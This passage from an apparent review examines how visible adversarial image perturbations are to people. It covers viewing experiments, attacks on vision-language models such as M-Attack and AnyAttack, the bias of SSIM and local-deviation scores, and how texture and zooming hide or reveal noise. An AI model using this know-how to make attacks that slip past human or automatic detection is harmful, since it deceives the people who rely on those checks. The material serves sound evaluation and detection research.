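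Eight of the ten changes were simple patterns that altered a chosen set of code values by the same amount, raising dark values and lowering light ones. For some of these patterns, the table gives the median size at which people noticed the change.

| Photograph | Code values changed | Just noticeable change (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Block of 8 by 12 pixels, all channels | 35 |
| Cat | Square of 101 by 101 pixels, all channels | 12 |
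| Cat | 288 scattered red values | 62 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | 288 scattered red values | 57.5 |
| Panda | 96 scattered pixels, all channels | 31 |
| Panda | Square of 101 by 101 pixels, all channels | 6 |
| Panda | Whole image, all channels | 9.5 |

If an L-infinity limit matched human vision, the last column would be constant for each photograph. No other norm of this family works either. When s code values each change by a levels, the p-norm is

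a × s^(1/p)

so for any p, two changes to the same number of values should become visible at the same size. For the 288 red values in the cat photograph, the sizes were 62 and 37.

The theory of vision explains some of these differences. On the panda, a change in all three channels alters brightness more than a change in red alone. With the standard brightness weights, a change of 57.5 levels in red changes brightness by about 17 levels. The square of that change, summed over 288 pixels, gives a total brightness energy of about 85,000. For 96 pixels that change by 31 levels in every channel, the total is about 92,000, assuming the channels move in the same direction. The two patterns therefore became visible at nearly the same brightness energy, though such close agreement may be partly luck.

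Sen and colleagues suggest that changes around the cat's eyes may have been easier to see because people look at eyes. But those changes were also close together, so they formed a coarser pattern than scattered dots, and coarser patterns are generally easier to see than single pixels.

People noticed smaller changes to the panda image when the changes were confined to a central square than when they covered the whole image. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's boundary made the changes easier to see. Changing the whole image mainly reduced its contrast, because dark values rose and light values fell. That fits the finding that people have trouble noticing a pattern that weakens existing detail.

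The other two changes in the experiment were real adversarial noise. On the panda, people noticed FGSM noise at a median total change of 1,068,581 levels, an average of 4.0 levels for each of the image's 268,203 code values. On the macaw, they noticed PGD noise at a median L2 norm of 1,049, a root-mean-square change of 2.0 levels. Both the average and the root-mean-square change are close to the 2 to 4 levels predicted for flat areas.

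These adjustments are less reliable than forced choices, because each participant decided what counted as "just noticeable". The photograph also changed in place at each key press, which may have drawn attention to the noise. All participants saw the trials in the same order, so practice could have made some patterns seem easier to notice than others.

The second experiment in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* found similar differences between attacks with the same ε. Ten participants picked the half of a set of images that looked more perturbed to them. They believed the other half were clean, but all the images were perturbed. The table compares their choices with the average root-mean-square change reported for each attack.

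| Attack, all at 16/255 | Root-mean-square change (levels) | Share of images chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14.5 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 | 54% |
| M-Attack | 9.2 | about 30% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 | about 30% |

The amount of noise explains part of the result, since people chose the two weaker attacks least often. But SSA-CWA was much harder to spot than AnyAttack even though it made slightly larger changes, so the pattern of the noise must matter too.

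### Scoring an attack with its own measure

Viewing tests take time and money, and many papers report only an automatic score. The score is of little use if the attack was designed to improve it. Such an attack will also tend to put noise where the score underestimates its visibility.

Luo and colleagues, for example, divide each change by the local standard deviation. In the strip of sky and gravel used to compare attacks, a change of 8 levels then scores 0.24 on the sky pixel at the boundary and 0.36 on one of the gravel pixels. A comparison using this score would therefore count moving the change from the gravel to the sky as an improvement, even though people would probably see it more easily in the sky.

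*GreedyFool* describes local standard deviation as proven effective for judging how visible adversarial changes are. Its demonstration shows that texture hides these changes better than flat areas do, but not that visibility falls in proportion to the standard deviation.

Using a different score doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because many scores share the same assumptions. For independent noise that leaves the average brightness unchanged, the usual SSIM formula gives roughly

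SSIM = (2s² + 58.5) / (2s² + n² + 58.5)

where s is the standard deviation of the patch and n is that of the noise. Noise of ±8 levels scores 0.48 on a perfectly flat patch and 0.97 on a patch with a standard deviation of 30. The second score is the same whether the patch shows gravel or a single sharp edge. An attack that places noise by local standard deviation will therefore get a good SSIM score almost automatically. This helps to explain the SSIM of 99% that Le and colleagues found for noise in textured regions.

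Scores based on neural networks can be biased in the other direction. Sen and colleagues measured how far their just-noticeable changes moved the internal signals of Inception v3. On the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD noise, even though both were just noticeable. The PGD noise moved the signals further because the attack had targeted this same network.

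Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 automatic image-quality measures with people's ratings of altered images. Even the best measure rarely correlated with the ratings above 0.3, and for three of the six attacks its correlation was close to zero. GPT-4o, a 2024 AI model that accepts images, wasn't a reliable substitute for human raters either. On a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), people gave the images from one attack an average of −0.52, while GPT-4o gave them +0.50. The measures might do better on noise than on recoloured or redrawn images, but researchers would have to check that against human judgements.

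### No thresholds region by region

No published experiment appears to measure people's detection thresholds for adversarial noise separately on sky, edges and textures. Göpfert and colleagues compared two ways of placing noise, at one level of attack success. Sen and colleagues found how strong adversarial noise must be for people to notice it, but only for noise over the whole image. The other studies report detection rates, also for whole images.

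The evidence for the limits in each region is therefore indirect and comes mostly from experiments with gratings, random noise and compression errors. No one seems to have tested directly whether a strong texture can hide 20 levels of adversarial noise.

### Learning what to look for

Göpfert and colleagues observe that people who have seen several attacked images quickly learn to recognise typical patterns, which depend on the network under attack. They also say that the noise they place in texture is barely perceptible even to people who have learned these patterns. Both claims are plausible, but their study didn't compare trained with untrained viewers, or early answers with late ones.

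People in the bird survey had a good opportunity to learn what the noise looked like, because each saw noise made against only one of two networks, in 40 of the 50 images. Learning may have contributed to the high detection rates, but the reported results don't show whether people improved during the survey.

Practice can't help much if the noise is too weak. In the experiment with tenth-of-a-second exposures, participants completed a median of 1,638 trials, but their average accuracy with the weakest noise was only 51%.

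Universal perturbations should be the easiest for viewers to learn, because the same pattern appears in every image. A viewer who has found the pattern on a clear sky could then look for it in gravel, as observers search for a known grating, instead of looking for any unexpected grain. Texture would still hide the pattern to some extent.

### Zooming in

The thresholds that Deng and Karam used assume a fixed viewing distance, but participants in online studies use their own screens and choose how far away to sit. None of the viewing tests described here varied the magnification, but the measured thresholds suggest how it would affect the noise's visibility.

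When a viewer enlarges an image four times, stripes of 16 cycles per degree become stripes of 4. On a plain background, their threshold contrast falls by a factor of about 9. On a strong texture, it falls by a factor of only 2.4 according to the gain-control estimate, because the eye also becomes more sensitive to the texture's own fine detail. Zooming in should therefore reveal noise hidden by texture much less than noise on a clear sky that is hard to see only because it is fine.

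Noise in texture would also be hard to find with software that amplifies faint detail. The magnification test by Zhang and colleagues divides by a value based mostly on the local standard deviation. That value is large in gravel, so the test amplifies the noise much less there than on smooth areas and leaves it mixed with the variation in the stones.
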